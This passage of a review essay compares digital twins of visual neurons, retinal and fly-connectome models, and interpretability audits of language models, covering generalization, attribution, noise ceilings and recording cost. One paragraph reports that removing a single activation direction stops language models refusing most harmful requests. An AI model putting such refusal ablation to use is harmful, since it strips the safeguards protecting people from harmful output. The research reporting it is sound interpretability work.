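*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) gives evidence on how common such errors are. It tested 38 networks as models of V4, using the recordings from Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's control experiment. Ren and Bashivan fitted each model to responses to the natural-looking images, then used it to predict responses to the synthesized ones. They kept only sites that responded consistently to repeats of the same image, so noise is unlikely to explain the results.

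| Correlation between prediction and response | Natural-looking images | Synthesized images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% of sites | 38% of sites |
| Below 0.4 | none | 40% of sites |

When Ren and Bashivan fitted a model to the synthesized images instead, it predicted responses to other synthesized images better but almost completely failed on the natural-looking ones. The same features could thus predict the neurons fairly well within each kind of image, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of suitable features. Weights fitted to one kind did not carry over to the other, which is roughly what the regression theory would lead us to expect.

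The choice of layer also affects how well a model predicts neural responses. In ResNet-50, the layer that best predicted responses to synthesized images was on average 1.29 layers later than the best layer for natural-looking images. Wang chose layers by their accuracy on natural images, as most studies do, so some of the twins might have controlled neurons better if they had used a later layer.

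Ren and Bashivan also found that adversarially trained networks often generalized much better to synthesized images, which fits the Harvard results. However, the most robust networks were not consistently the best. A network's ability to recognize objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture did not predict how well it generalized to synthesized images. Combining the predictions of several networks improved accuracy, presumably because their errors differ.

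McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, looked for unreliable brain models without showing anyone a new image. They fitted 14 networks, along with several robust versions of ResNet-50, to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Then they searched for image changes, too small for people to notice, that would shift the predicted response of regions selective for faces, bodies or places. These changes shifted the predictions of all the standard models a lot, while shuffled versions had little effect. The models differed far more in this sensitivity than in prediction accuracy. Changes designed for one standard model often failed to affect the others, whereas those designed for robust models were more likely to transfer.

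The failure to transfer is the more convincing evidence, because models that disagree about an image cannot all be right. McNeal and Ratan Murty also argue that a good model of the brain should not react to changes that people can't see. This is plausible, but Gaziv and colleagues' recordings give some reason to doubt it. At one site in IT, natural images produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while subtly altered versions produced 514 on average. Gaziv and colleagues call these changes nearly imperceptible, though McNeal and Ratan Murty class them as perceptible. At least some neurons seem to be highly sensitive to small, well-chosen changes, so a model that is sensitive to such changes isn't necessarily wrong. Finding out whether it is requires showing the altered images to the animal.

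### Equal scores with different internals

The attribution problem is worse for methods that describe a twin's internal features, because two twins can predict equally well with different features. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* compares eight architectures trained on the same recordings from the primary visual cortex of three freely running mice. Two of them had nearly equal prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on the output of its visual layers to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. The classifier was right 77.6% of the time for the twin that scored 0.527 and 61.4% of the time for the one that scored 0.533, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

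The same twins scored almost identically on another test, detecting a faint target in noise (0.908 and 0.906). So they differ more in which information they make easy to read than in overall quality. Across all eight architectures, though, better prediction tended to go with better decoding of orientation (correlation 0.79).

An interpretability method could find a clear code for orientation in the first twin and a weaker one in the second, and be correct about both. The disagreement would not be evidence against the method, but at least one of the results would be misleading about the mouse. Neither the prediction scores nor the decoding tests show which. This situation is much like finding several valid circuits for one task, except that here the circuits belong to different networks, and the aim is to understand a third network, the one in the mouse.

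### A loop closed on the twin

The final test in *Letting the neural code speak* also uses the twin instead of the neuron. For each of 205 neurons in macaque V4 and 438 in V1, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through a twin and picked the 15 with the highest predicted response. Google's language model Gemini condensed captions of these photographs into a description of what excites the neuron. The image generator Imagen made new pictures from the description, and a program rotated, scaled and shifted them to suit the neuron. For neurons with enough baseline activity, the researchers did the same with the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted response.

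A description passed if the predicted response to the best resulting picture was among the most extreme 5% of predicted responses to photographs. As a baseline, the researchers rotated, scaled and shifted random ImageNet photographs in the same way.

| Neurons for which the best picture passed | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
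| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

All of these figures are predictions by the twins. The researchers worry that the parts of their procedure share biases. The training data of Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin's backbone all overlap heavily with ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs. A feature common in ImageNet is therefore easy for Gemini to describe and for Imagen to draw, and it is likely to register in the twin. The outputs of the three models might be consistent with one another but wrong about the neuron.

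The random photographs partly address this worry. They go through the same twin and come from the same collection, but they rarely pass, so a description must contain something specific to its neuron's twin. As the researchers acknowledge, the baseline can't show whether the descriptions would hold for images unlike those in ImageNet. It also compares generated pictures with real photographs, so Imagen's style might excite the twin whatever the picture shows. Pictures generated from another neuron's description would control for this better.

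The researchers give two reasons for trusting the twins. First, they kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses to new photographs correlated above 0.4 (84% of the neurons in V1 and 52% in V4). Second, an earlier study by a team that included some of the same researchers tested twins of similar design on living neurons. In that study, *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke and colleagues found that synthesized images excited V4 neurons more than matched natural images did. The test covered 55 neurons, a small fraction of those recorded. The paper's reviewers pointed out that Willeke and colleagues had used only one architecture, ResNet-50, so the synthesized images might partly reflect the network rather than the neurons.

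The Harvard experiments give another reason, at least for V4. The twin's backbone there is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, one of the kinds of network that controlled neurons best. The regression theory is also somewhat reassuring, because the descriptions come from photographs and the generated pictures mostly look like photographs, so the procedure stays near the images on which a twin is most reliable. The twin's errors would be much more likely to affect a pixel search.

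The loop is a good test of whether a description fits the twin, and descriptions can clearly fail it, as the descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons show. But when a description fails, the cause is uncertain. Words may be too coarse for fine stripes, the generator may draw the stripes badly, or there may be too many different ways to suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover. The researchers say they can't tell which.

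The loop cannot detect an error in the twin, because the twin both selects the photographs behind each description and grades the pictures made from it. Suppose a twin responds to fur, as the standard twin does in the face regions, while the neuron responds to the outline of a face. Photographs of furry animals would top the twin's list, Gemini would write "fur", Imagen would draw fur, and the description would pass.

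Two easier checks could catch some of these errors before new experiments on the animal. Researchers could test whether the description predicts the neuron's recorded responses to photographs that weren't used to train the twin. They could also use a second twin with a different backbone to predict the neuron's responses to the pictures, since even twins that control neurons badly can sometimes predict responses to another twin's images correctly. But the recorded photographs may not include a face without fur or fur without a face, and the second twin may have learned the same shortcut from the same recordings. Researchers would have to show the monkey both kinds of picture to separate the two explanations.

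## Internal mechanisms checked against real cells and wiring

To test a claim about mechanism, researchers have to examine or interfere with the parts that produce a response. In an artificial network, they can easily read every weight, record every unit, and rerun the same input with any unit set to any value. In an animal, they can record some of the cells and switch a few on or off, but they rarely know how strongly one cell drives another.

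Mineault and colleagues sort brain research into three levels: the task a brain solves, the algorithm it uses, and how its cells carry out that algorithm. In 2024 they thought capturing everything at the third level with detailed simulations would take many years. For small parts of a brain, researchers already have some of what such a simulation would need. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues worked from a wiring map of 64 cell types in the fruit fly. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025), Shin, Ogando and colleagues recorded about 2,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 and used light to switch on about 20 chosen neurons.

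Each of these studies lacked something that researchers automatically have with an artificial network. The fly map left out the electrical properties of the cells, and the mouse experiment had no wiring map. The MICrONS data that Ding and colleagues analyzed combine activity with wiring, but nobody can run new experiments on the mouse they came from.

### A network fitted to the retina

The retina is the closest biological counterpart to a planted circuit. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to interneurons, mainly bipolar and amacrine cells, which drive the ganglion cells that send signals to the brain. Researchers have spent decades recording from the interneurons and blocking them with drugs to learn how they produce particular ganglion-cell responses. If an interpretability method identifies the interneurons behind a response, researchers can check the result against this independent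 evidence.

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, made this comparison with a three-layer network fitted to the ganglion cells of salamanders. The training data contained natural scenes and the ganglion cells' responses, but no recordings of interneurons. The first hidden layer has eight types of unit, each repeated across the image. Tanaka and colleagues split the predicted firing rate $r$ into a contribution $A_c$ from each type:

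$$r=\sum_{c=1}^{8}A_c,\qquad A_c=(W_c * s)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_c}\Big|_{\alpha s}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $s$ is the recent stimulus, $W_c * s$ is how strongly it drives type $c$, $z_c$ is the activity of that type, and $F$ is the network's output. The integral averages the slope of the output as the stimulus grows from a blank gray screen to full strength, much as EAP-IG averages slopes between two prompts. This form applies when the whole screen flashes, so every unit of a type responds the same way. For moving bars, the researchers kept a separate contribution for each horizontal position. They then built a smaller network from the types that contributed most.

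They applied the method to four effects that earlier experiments had found in real retinas and that the fitted network reproduced:

- Latency coding: ganglion cells fire sooner after a bigger change in brightness.
- Motion anticipation: the wave of activity caused by a moving bar shifts forward, which makes up for delays in the retina.
- Motion reversal: cells fire a burst at a fixed time after a moving bar turns back.
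- Omitted stimulus response: when a regular series of flashes stops, cells fire a large burst at about the time the next response was due.

For latency coding, the method pointed to two pathways. An OFF pathway, which responds to dimming, quickly excites the ganglion cell. An ON pathway, which responds to brightening, inhibits it slightly later, and more strongly when the dimming is greater. Suppose a weak dimming produces excitation of 2, 4 and 5 at three successive moments and no inhibition, so the response peaks at the third moment. A stronger dimming doubles the excitation to 4, 8 and 10, but late inhibition removes 0, 1 and 5. That leaves 4, 7 and 5, so the peak comes one moment earlier.

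Other researchers had already proposed this mechanism after experiments with drugs, and Tanaka and colleagues considered it consistent with all existing experimental facts. Their mechanisms for the two motion effects also broadly agreed with earlier proposals. Existing theories of the omitted stimulus response had failed to explain the timing of the burst. Tanaka and colleagues proposed a new mechanism for this response, with one OFF pathway and two ON pathways.

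Much the same team published a fuller study four years later. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, used the same kind of network and the same attribution method, but two of the four mechanisms changed:

| Effect | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Latency coding | A fast OFF pathway excites and a slow ON pathway inhibits | Both ON and OFF pathways excite and inhibit, with more inhibition at high contrast |
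| Omitted stimulus response | One OFF and two ON pathways | Two OFF pathways and one ON pathway |

The 2023 account of latency coding fits the old drug experiments better than the earlier one. When the experimenters blocked the ON pathway, the OFF pathway still showed latency coding, which is hard to explain if the inhibition comes only from the ON pathway. The biological evidence therefore did reveal an error, but only when it was reexamined. For the omitted stimulus response, drug experiments suggest that ON bipolar cells are necessary, but both versions include an ON pathway, so this evidence doesn't favor either one. The change between versions shows why it matters to check, as Tanaka and colleagues had suggested, whether networks with different starting weights, architectures and recordings yield the same reduced mechanism.

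### Hidden units beside real interneurons

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared the network's hidden units with 43 real interneurons from other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. They showed the same flickering checkerboard to the cells and the network. For each cell, they searched all 16 types of hidden unit at every position for the one whose activity correlated best with the cell's.

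The paper plots the correlations as histograms, without giving an average, and judges them against a benchmark. Two real interneurons of the same type also respond slightly differently, so the best match between one interneuron and another indicates how good a match the network could achieve. The hidden units matched the interneurons about as well as the interneurons matched one another. There were further controls:

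- Networks trained from different random starting weights had very similar hidden units.
- Networks fitted to different retinas tended to share the units that best matched real interneurons.
- As the researchers allowed more types of hidden unit, the ones that resembled real interneurons appeared early.

This is impressive for a network that was never trained on interneuron recordings, but the benchmark may be too easy. The retina has more than 50 types of interneuron and the sample had only 43 cells, mostly OFF cells, so some of them probably had no real partner of their own type. Picking the best match from 16 types at many positions also raises the correlation. It would help to know how well an untrained network of the same design would score in the same search.

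The interneuron recordings mainly test the digital twin, by showing that it contains units with the right responses. The attribution method is used to identify which of those units produce a given effect, and only the drug experiments provide evidence on whether it does so correctly. The network's wiring also differs from the retina's. A hidden unit can excite some cells and inhibit others, which most retinal cells cannot do, and the network lacks the direct route from bipolar to ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell.

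The choice of training images affected the mechanism too. Networks fitted to the same ganglion cells' responses to random flicker did not produce the omitted stimulus response, and one that the researchers examined lacked the ON type involved in it. Networks fitted to jittered photographs did not reproduce the retina's response to an object moving against its background, but new networks trained on films of swimming fish did.

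### The same wiring, opposite answers

Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections by repeating their wiring map of the fly's visual system across the eye. Synapse counts set the relative strengths of connections between the same two types of cell, and data on the cells' chemical messengers and receptors determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell reacts. The researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

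They trained 50 such networks and compared the best ten with the results of 26 published studies. The typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or dimming is known. But networks with the same wiring and random values for the 734 numbers also predicted these preferences well, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which connections excite and which inhibit.

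Motion was a harder test. The trained networks correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells feeding them have no preferred direction. The random networks predicted direction poorly.

The 50 trained networks did not all agree, however. For T4c, a subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies, they fell into three groups:

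| Preferred direction of T4c | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Up (correct) | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The first two groups differ in how Mi4 and Mi9, two types of cell that inhibit T4 from either side, respond to light. In the correct group, as in real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to dimming. In the second group these preferences are reversed, and so is the direction that T4c prefers. The networks have identical wiring and their errors differ by less than half a percent, so the wiring and the task together barely favor the correct mechanism over the reversed one. One recording can distinguish them, because keeping only the networks in which T4c prefers upward motion also gives the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

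Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their approach on artificial networks whose unit responses they knew. They built networks that classify handwritten digits, then trained new networks on the same task, using only the knowledge of which units were connected. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the responses of corresponding units had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the median fell to 0.38. When the new networks were also given noisy estimates of the connection strengths, it stayed above 0.9 across this range. The results for sparse networks are encouraging because real brains are sparsely connected, but a method that works on the fly brain could do badly on a denser circuit.

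Analyses of the fly's whole brain also draw different conclusions from its wiring. Some find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models how activity would spread and finds small groups of neurons that act nearly independently, so stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. The paper acknowledges that researchers will have to perturb real neurons to find out how well signals spread across the brain.

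In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm *C. elegans* one at a time, recorded how others responded, and found that the signals differed from predictions based on the wiring. A wiring map leaves out a good deal. Lappalainen and colleagues mention electrical synapses and neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how neurons respond to their inputs. Their own fly model includes neither.

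The weights of a compiled network, in contrast, determine everything it computes. This difference will matter more as more nervous systems are mapped. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects it to become common to know far more about a nervous system's structure than about its function. From the fly's wiring alone, Seung predicts that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. Recordings from these cells could show the prediction to be wrong.

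### Switching on chosen neurons

Shin and colleagues intervened in a living brain in a way that resembles patching. They studied illusory contours, edges that people and many animals see where the image contains none. In mouse V1, about 4% of the neurons in the layer studied were "IC-encoders", which responded when the pieces of an image lined up to suggest a bar, but not when the same pieces appeared in other combinations. Other neurons, called segment responders, responded to the individual pieces.

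The researchers first trained a classifier to tell from neural activity which of four images a mouse was seeing. It tended to label a real bar as the matching illusory one, which suggests that the two produce similar activity. The tendency disappeared when they set the IC-encoders' activity to zero in the classifier's input. Because this intervention changed only the classifier's input, it shows that these cells carry the information, but not whether they affect other neurons.

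To test that, they identified both groups of neurons while the mice looked at images. Then, with no image on the screen, they used focused light to switch on about 18 IC-encoders or 22 segment responders. They gave the classifier only the neurons more than 50 micrometers from every target, to exclude cells that the light might have activated directly. After they switched on IC-encoders, the classifier chose the corresponding illusory-bar image in a median of 37% of trials, against 25% for guessing. For segment responders, the median was 23%. When the mice had seen the images, the classifier was right 48% of the time.

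The comparison with segment responders makes this convincing, because stimulating any 20 neurons might disturb the rest. As another control, the researchers stimulated neurons that preferred the recombined images, matched to the IC-encoders in number and selectivity. These neurons did much less than the IC-encoders to recreate the activity that their own preferred images produce.

The result shows that IC-encoders can produce part of the pattern that an illusory bar produces. Researchers would have to switch these cells off while a mouse looks at such a bar to show that the pattern depends on them. Activating the cells is also cruder than patching, which gives a component exactly the activity it had on another input.

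Shin and colleagues used recorded responses to choose which neurons to stimulate. They could not have used most digital twins to make this choice, because the recorded neurons typically appear only as outputs. A circuit finder would return hidden units that don't correspond to particular cells in the animal. The fly network is different because each unit stands for an identified type of cell at a known position, so researchers could in principle test a circuit found in it by silencing those cells in a fly.

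The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) trained one on a transformer that decodes what a mouse was seeing from recordings of its visual cortex. The transformer was trained on hundreds of sessions with 256 mice. It identified the direction of moving stripes about 45% of the time, and more than 40% of the time when its activations were passed through the SAE. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The SAE's latents were more selective than the transformer's own activations. A typical latent responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for a typical activation.

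Freeman and colleagues then switched off the latents tuned to one direction, and accuracy fell mainly for that direction. Switching off the latents associated with one type of inhibitory neuron, called SST, reduced the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 73% to 56% but did not affect accuracy for another type, VIP. They compare this to lesion experiments in neuroscience. But they removed parts of a decoder, as Shin and colleagues did when they set the IC-encoders to zero in their classifier, so the results are about how the transformer uses the recordings.

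In the only comparison with biology, latents associated with VIP neurons were more sharply tuned to direction than those associated with SST neurons across eight SAEs, matching the known difference between the neurons themselves. This is mild support, because a single comparison between two cell types could easily match by chance. A partly random SAE would also be a more demanding baseline than the transformer's own activations, given how well such SAEs score on language models.

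### Which claims an experiment can settle

The access that researchers need depends on what they want to establish. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, make this precise. An experiment can certify a claim about a mechanism only if its results separate the true mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. They measure the separation as

$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'\in\overline{\mathcal H}_c}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

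Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, and $\overline{\mathcal H}_c$ contains the mechanisms that would make the claim false, along with any on the boundary. Each action $a$ is something the experimenter can do, such as swapping a component's activity and reading the output, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use it. $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of results from action $a$ under $\theta$, and the KL divergence measures the average evidence one trial provides against the rival $\theta'$. The formula uses the rival that is hardest to rule out and the best division of trials.

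Suppose researchers accept at most a probability $\alpha$ of certifying a false claim. If $D^*$ is zero, no procedure that meets this limit can certify the claim with probability above $\alpha$ even when it is true, however much data it uses. If $D^*$ is positive, a procedure that meets the limit and is sure to eventually certify the claim when it is true needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

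For example, a claim might be that swapping a certain component changes a network's answer more than half the time. The hardest rival to rule out has a rate of 50%. If the true rate is 90%, $D^*$ is about 0.37, and at $\alpha=5\%$ the minimum is $3.0/0.37$, or about 8 trials. If the true rate is 55%, $D^*$ is only 0.005 and the minimum rises to about 600 trials.

He and colleagues use two networks of four on-off units to show how a claim can be impossible to decide from behavior. In the first network, each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units make random errors and are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. In the second, the units form a chain in which each copies the one before it and is correct 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two steps later, from unit 1 in the first network and from unit 3 in the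 chain.

In the first network, the starting states of the other three units cancel out over two steps, so without errors the output would equal the input. Errors multiply the strength of this link by $2p-1$ for each unit with reliability $p$, which gives $0.56\times0.60\times0.66\times0.70\approx0.155$. The chain's two copying steps give $0.394^2\approx0.155$. In both networks, the output therefore matches the input about 57.8% of the time, whatever the input and the other units' starting states.

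The claim tested concerns integrated information, $\varphi$, which one controversial theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system's parts act as a whole. It is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output could run a million trials without learning which network it is. Also recording one unit in between could bring the odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units could do so in about four trials.

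The two complex-cell circuits discussed earlier pose the same problem. $D^*$ is zero for any experiment that shows images and records only from the complex cell, but recording from one of that cell's inputs could distinguish the circuits.

Leaving even one unit unrecorded can make it impossible to determine $\varphi$. Suppose the experimenter sets all four units in the first kind of network but records only three of them, one step later. The fourth unit's reliability affects only its own next state, which isn't recorded. Networks whose $\varphi$ differs by as much as 1.13 bits then produce the same data, and $\varphi$ cannot exceed 1.21 bits in a system of this size. More trials don't help, but recording the fourth unit would, and waiting another step for its state to affect the others can too. In an animal experiment, most of the cells are unrecorded. Whether that matters depends on the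 claim, since many other facts about the network are easy to establish without recording the fourth unit.

### Certified claims about language models

Researchers can record and change everything inside a language model, but they cannot try every prompt, so claims about circuits still rest on samples. He et al. looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to a task. They replaced those heads' outputs at the last word with the same heads' outputs on a second prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. They considered a set sufficient if this worked more than 90% of the time.

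GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for the "Mary and John" task. Five models with the same architecture needed two each, although all six were at least 98.9% accurate. Simply estimating the success rate from a sample often led to false claims about circuit size. When thresholds were set so that a claim was false by half a percentage point, testing every candidate set on the same prompts still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certification procedure accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

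They then audited seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each. Before each audit, they registered the claim, the sets of heads they would test and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and for 89% the number fell within the range they had predicted. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

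Showing that some set of heads is sufficient takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set is, because the second claim requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

He and colleagues also certified, with 120 to 200 queries per model, that removing a single direction from the activations stops a model from refusing most harmful requests. In the five models they tested, the refusal rate on these requests fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

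He and colleagues registered claims that a pilot study had already suggested were true. The audits therefore mainly show that they could confirm such claims with a predictable amount of resources, and 220 out of 223 is not a success rate for interpretability. A certified set is also less than a complete circuit. The swapped outputs come from a full run on the second prompt, in which earlier parts of the model have already computed which name occurs twice. Three heads may be enough to deliver the answer, but the certificate doesn't show how the model computed it.

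## Noise, recording time and cost

The largest of He and colleagues' audits needed about 45,000 interventions on a language model. In the inception loop, Walker and Sinz showed a mouse each image for half a second, followed by a blank screen for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that pace, showing 45,000 images would take more than 11 hours. Researchers also have to show the same images many times, because a living neuron responds differently each time.

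### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect digital twin cannot predict how a neuron's response will vary between repeats of one image. A low score can therefore mean that the twin is bad or that the neuron is noisy. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) explains how to separate the two.

Suppose researchers show each image $N$ times and average the $N$ responses. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that any model could reach with these averages, and dividing the model's actual correlation by it gives the noise-corrected correlation:

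$$\mathrm{CC}_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+E/N}},\qquad \mathrm{CC}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\mathrm{CC}}{\mathrm{CC}_{\max}}.$$

Here $S$ is the signal variance, or how much the neuron's true average response varies between images, and $E$ is the noise variance, or how much its response varies between repeats of the same image.

Nobody can observe $S$ and $E$ directly, but repeats make it possible to estimate them. Within a single run through the images, the responses have a variance of $V_1=S+E$. The averaged responses have a variance of $V_N=S+E/N$, because averaging shrinks the noise and leaves the signal alone. Solving these two equations gives

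$$S=\frac{N V_N-V_1}{N-1}.$$

For example, suppose with 10 repeats $V_1$ is 5 and $V_{10}$ is 1.4. Then $S=(14-5)/9=1$ and $E=4$, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/1.4}\approx0.85$. A twin with a raw correlation of 0.6 has a corrected score of about 0.71. If the researchers had compared the twin with single responses instead of averages, the ceiling would have been $\sqrt{1/5}\approx0.45$.

An older method splits the repeats into two halves and correlates their averages. In this example, the correlation $h$ between halves would be about 0.56, and the formula $\sqrt{2/(1+1/h)}$ gives the same ceiling of 0.85. But each split gives a slightly different estimate, and there are 92,378 ways to split 20 repeats in half, so Schoppe and colleagues recommend the direct calculation.

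Schoppe and colleagues accept that correlation ignores scale, because multiplying the predictions by a constant corrects errors of scale. In a closed-loop test, however, a constant that works for photographs may not work for synthesized images, so researchers also need to compare the sizes of the predicted and measured responses.

Walker and Sinz estimated the ceiling differently, by correlating each response with the average of the other nine responses to the same image. Their twins reached 77.8% of this ceiling. For this comparison they held the twins' behavioral inputs constant, because a twin that received the mouse's running and pupil width could exceed a ceiling based on images alone. Their ceiling is slightly too low because an average of nine responses is still noisy. For the neuron in the example, the ceiling would be 0.37, but a perfect twin would score 0.45. The 77.8% therefore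 probably overstates the twins' accuracy somewhat.

### How many repeats a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether an image evokes 85% or 100% of a neuron's best response. They compare it with the neuron's best image, and the standard deviation between repeats is half the best response. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of repeats needed for each image is about

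$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.84\times0.5^2}{0.15^2}\approx174,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the difference to detect, both as shares of the best response. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

At 0.9 seconds per presentation, 174 repeats of both images take about 5 minutes. But each neuron needs its own pair of images, so testing 150 neurons takes about 13 hours. Fitting a twin uses recording time more efficiently, because every photograph provides data on all the recorded neurons.

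Each of Walker and Sinz's later sessions used 20 repeats, and with that many the same test would detect the shortfall only about 16% of the time. With 20 repeats, the difference measured for one neuron has a standard error of 16% of the best response. Averaging over 150 neurons reduces the standard error to about 1.3%, if the true shortfall is the same in all of them. So a closed-loop experiment can give convincing evidence about a group of neurons even when the results for most of the individual neurons are inconclusive.

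Researchers can show images faster to monkeys. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) fitted 15 images into each 2.1-second trial. At that pace, the 13 hours would shrink to about two, excluding breaks between trials. But a shorter presentation gives the neuron less time to fire, which probably makes each response noisier. The required number of repeats grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the standard deviation would raise the number of repeats from 174 to almost 700.

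### What still varies in an artificial network

A trained network with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it processes the same image, so one pass per image is enough. A compiled network can be small enough to test on every possible input. For example, a network that accepts one to four tokens from a vocabulary of four has only 340 possible inputs.

Some randomness remains in tests of interpretability methods on artificial networks:

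- The training seed sets the random starting weights, and networks with different seeds may learn different mechanisms.
- The choice of prompts affects any average. If an intervention works on 90% of prompts, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points.
- When an intervention takes its replacement activations from another prompt, the result depends on which prompt the researchers draw.

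Running the same test again doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompts, replacement activations or training seed. Testing more prompts and drawing more replacement activations takes little compute, but each new seed requires training another network. Differences between seeds are therefore more like differences between animals than noise between repeated trials.

### Recording enough to fit a twin

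Mineault and colleagues estimated how much recording a twin needs by combining results from ten studies. They found that accuracy rises with total recording time $t$ roughly as

$$\text{share of explainable variance explained}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\log t+c)}},$$

where explainable variance is the part that is not noise, and $a$ and $c$ depend on the brain area. Extending the curves to 80% gave about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4.

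These estimates are rough because the studies used different images and processed their data differently. Nearly all of them used natural images rather than movies. The test images also resembled the training images, so Mineault and colleagues call this a best case. A closed-loop test is harder because synthesized images can be very unlike the training data, but choosing more informative images could shorten the recording.

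A recording with a temporarily inserted probe lasts at most 3 to 4 hours, so the estimated 26 hours for V4 would take at least seven sessions. Mineault and colleagues think researchers would probably need permanently implanted electrodes, or a method such as calcium imaging that lets them combine recordings from several days.

### Sharing a core between animals

Mineault and colleagues found that a twin's core needs far more data than the readouts for individual neurons. In one set of mouse recordings, the parameter that sets how steeply accuracy rises with the logarithm of the data was 1.13 for the readouts and 0.15 for the core. A bad core also limits the readout. If the core can capture at most 70% of a neuron's explainable variance, recording longer from that neuron won't raise the twin above 70%.

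A core, unlike a readout, can learn from many animals. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted the remaining parts of the twin to new mice. These twins needed less than 30 minutes of recording to pass a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 in every new mouse, while twins trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes.

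A noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 is a lower standard than the one behind the estimates of 3, 8 and 26 hours. Squaring the correlation gives roughly the share of explainable variance, which is about 42% here, and reaching 80% would require a correlation of about 0.89. The core also takes time to build. If it saves half an hour per mouse, it would take about 30 mice to recover the original 900 minutes.

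A shared core is most valuable when more recording is impossible. In the MICrONS project, researchers had to finish 14 recordings of one mouse in a short period before destroying the tissue to map its wiring. Each recording provided 42 minutes of training data on average. With the shared core, the median noise-corrected correlation rose from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

The largest recent study suggests that the amount of data still limits how well networks predict neural activity. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) combined 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, covering more than 2.3 million neurons. Predictions kept improving with more data, but increasing network size beyond about 80 million parameters helped little. The gains from data were also modest. One of the smaller networks predicted a second of activity from the video and the preceding second of activity. The correlation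 between its predictions and single responses rose from 0.25 after training on 8 sessions to 0.32 after training on all 323.

Willeke and colleagues did not correct their scores for the noise ceiling. Uncorrected scores are reasonable for comparing models on the same recordings, but they do not show how close the twins are to explaining 80% of the explainable variance, so they cannot be used to confirm or replace Mineault and colleagues' estimates.

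### What a twin saves

A twin can replace many hours of recording. Like *Letting the neural code speak*, Karantzas and colleagues' study used twins to screen 1.2 million photographs for each neuron. Showing that many photographs once would take 300 hours at the pace of the mouse experiment, or about 47 hours at the faster pace of Karantzas and colleagues' recordings. They showed 7,500 to 15,000 photographs per session, which took 18 to 35 minutes of viewing.

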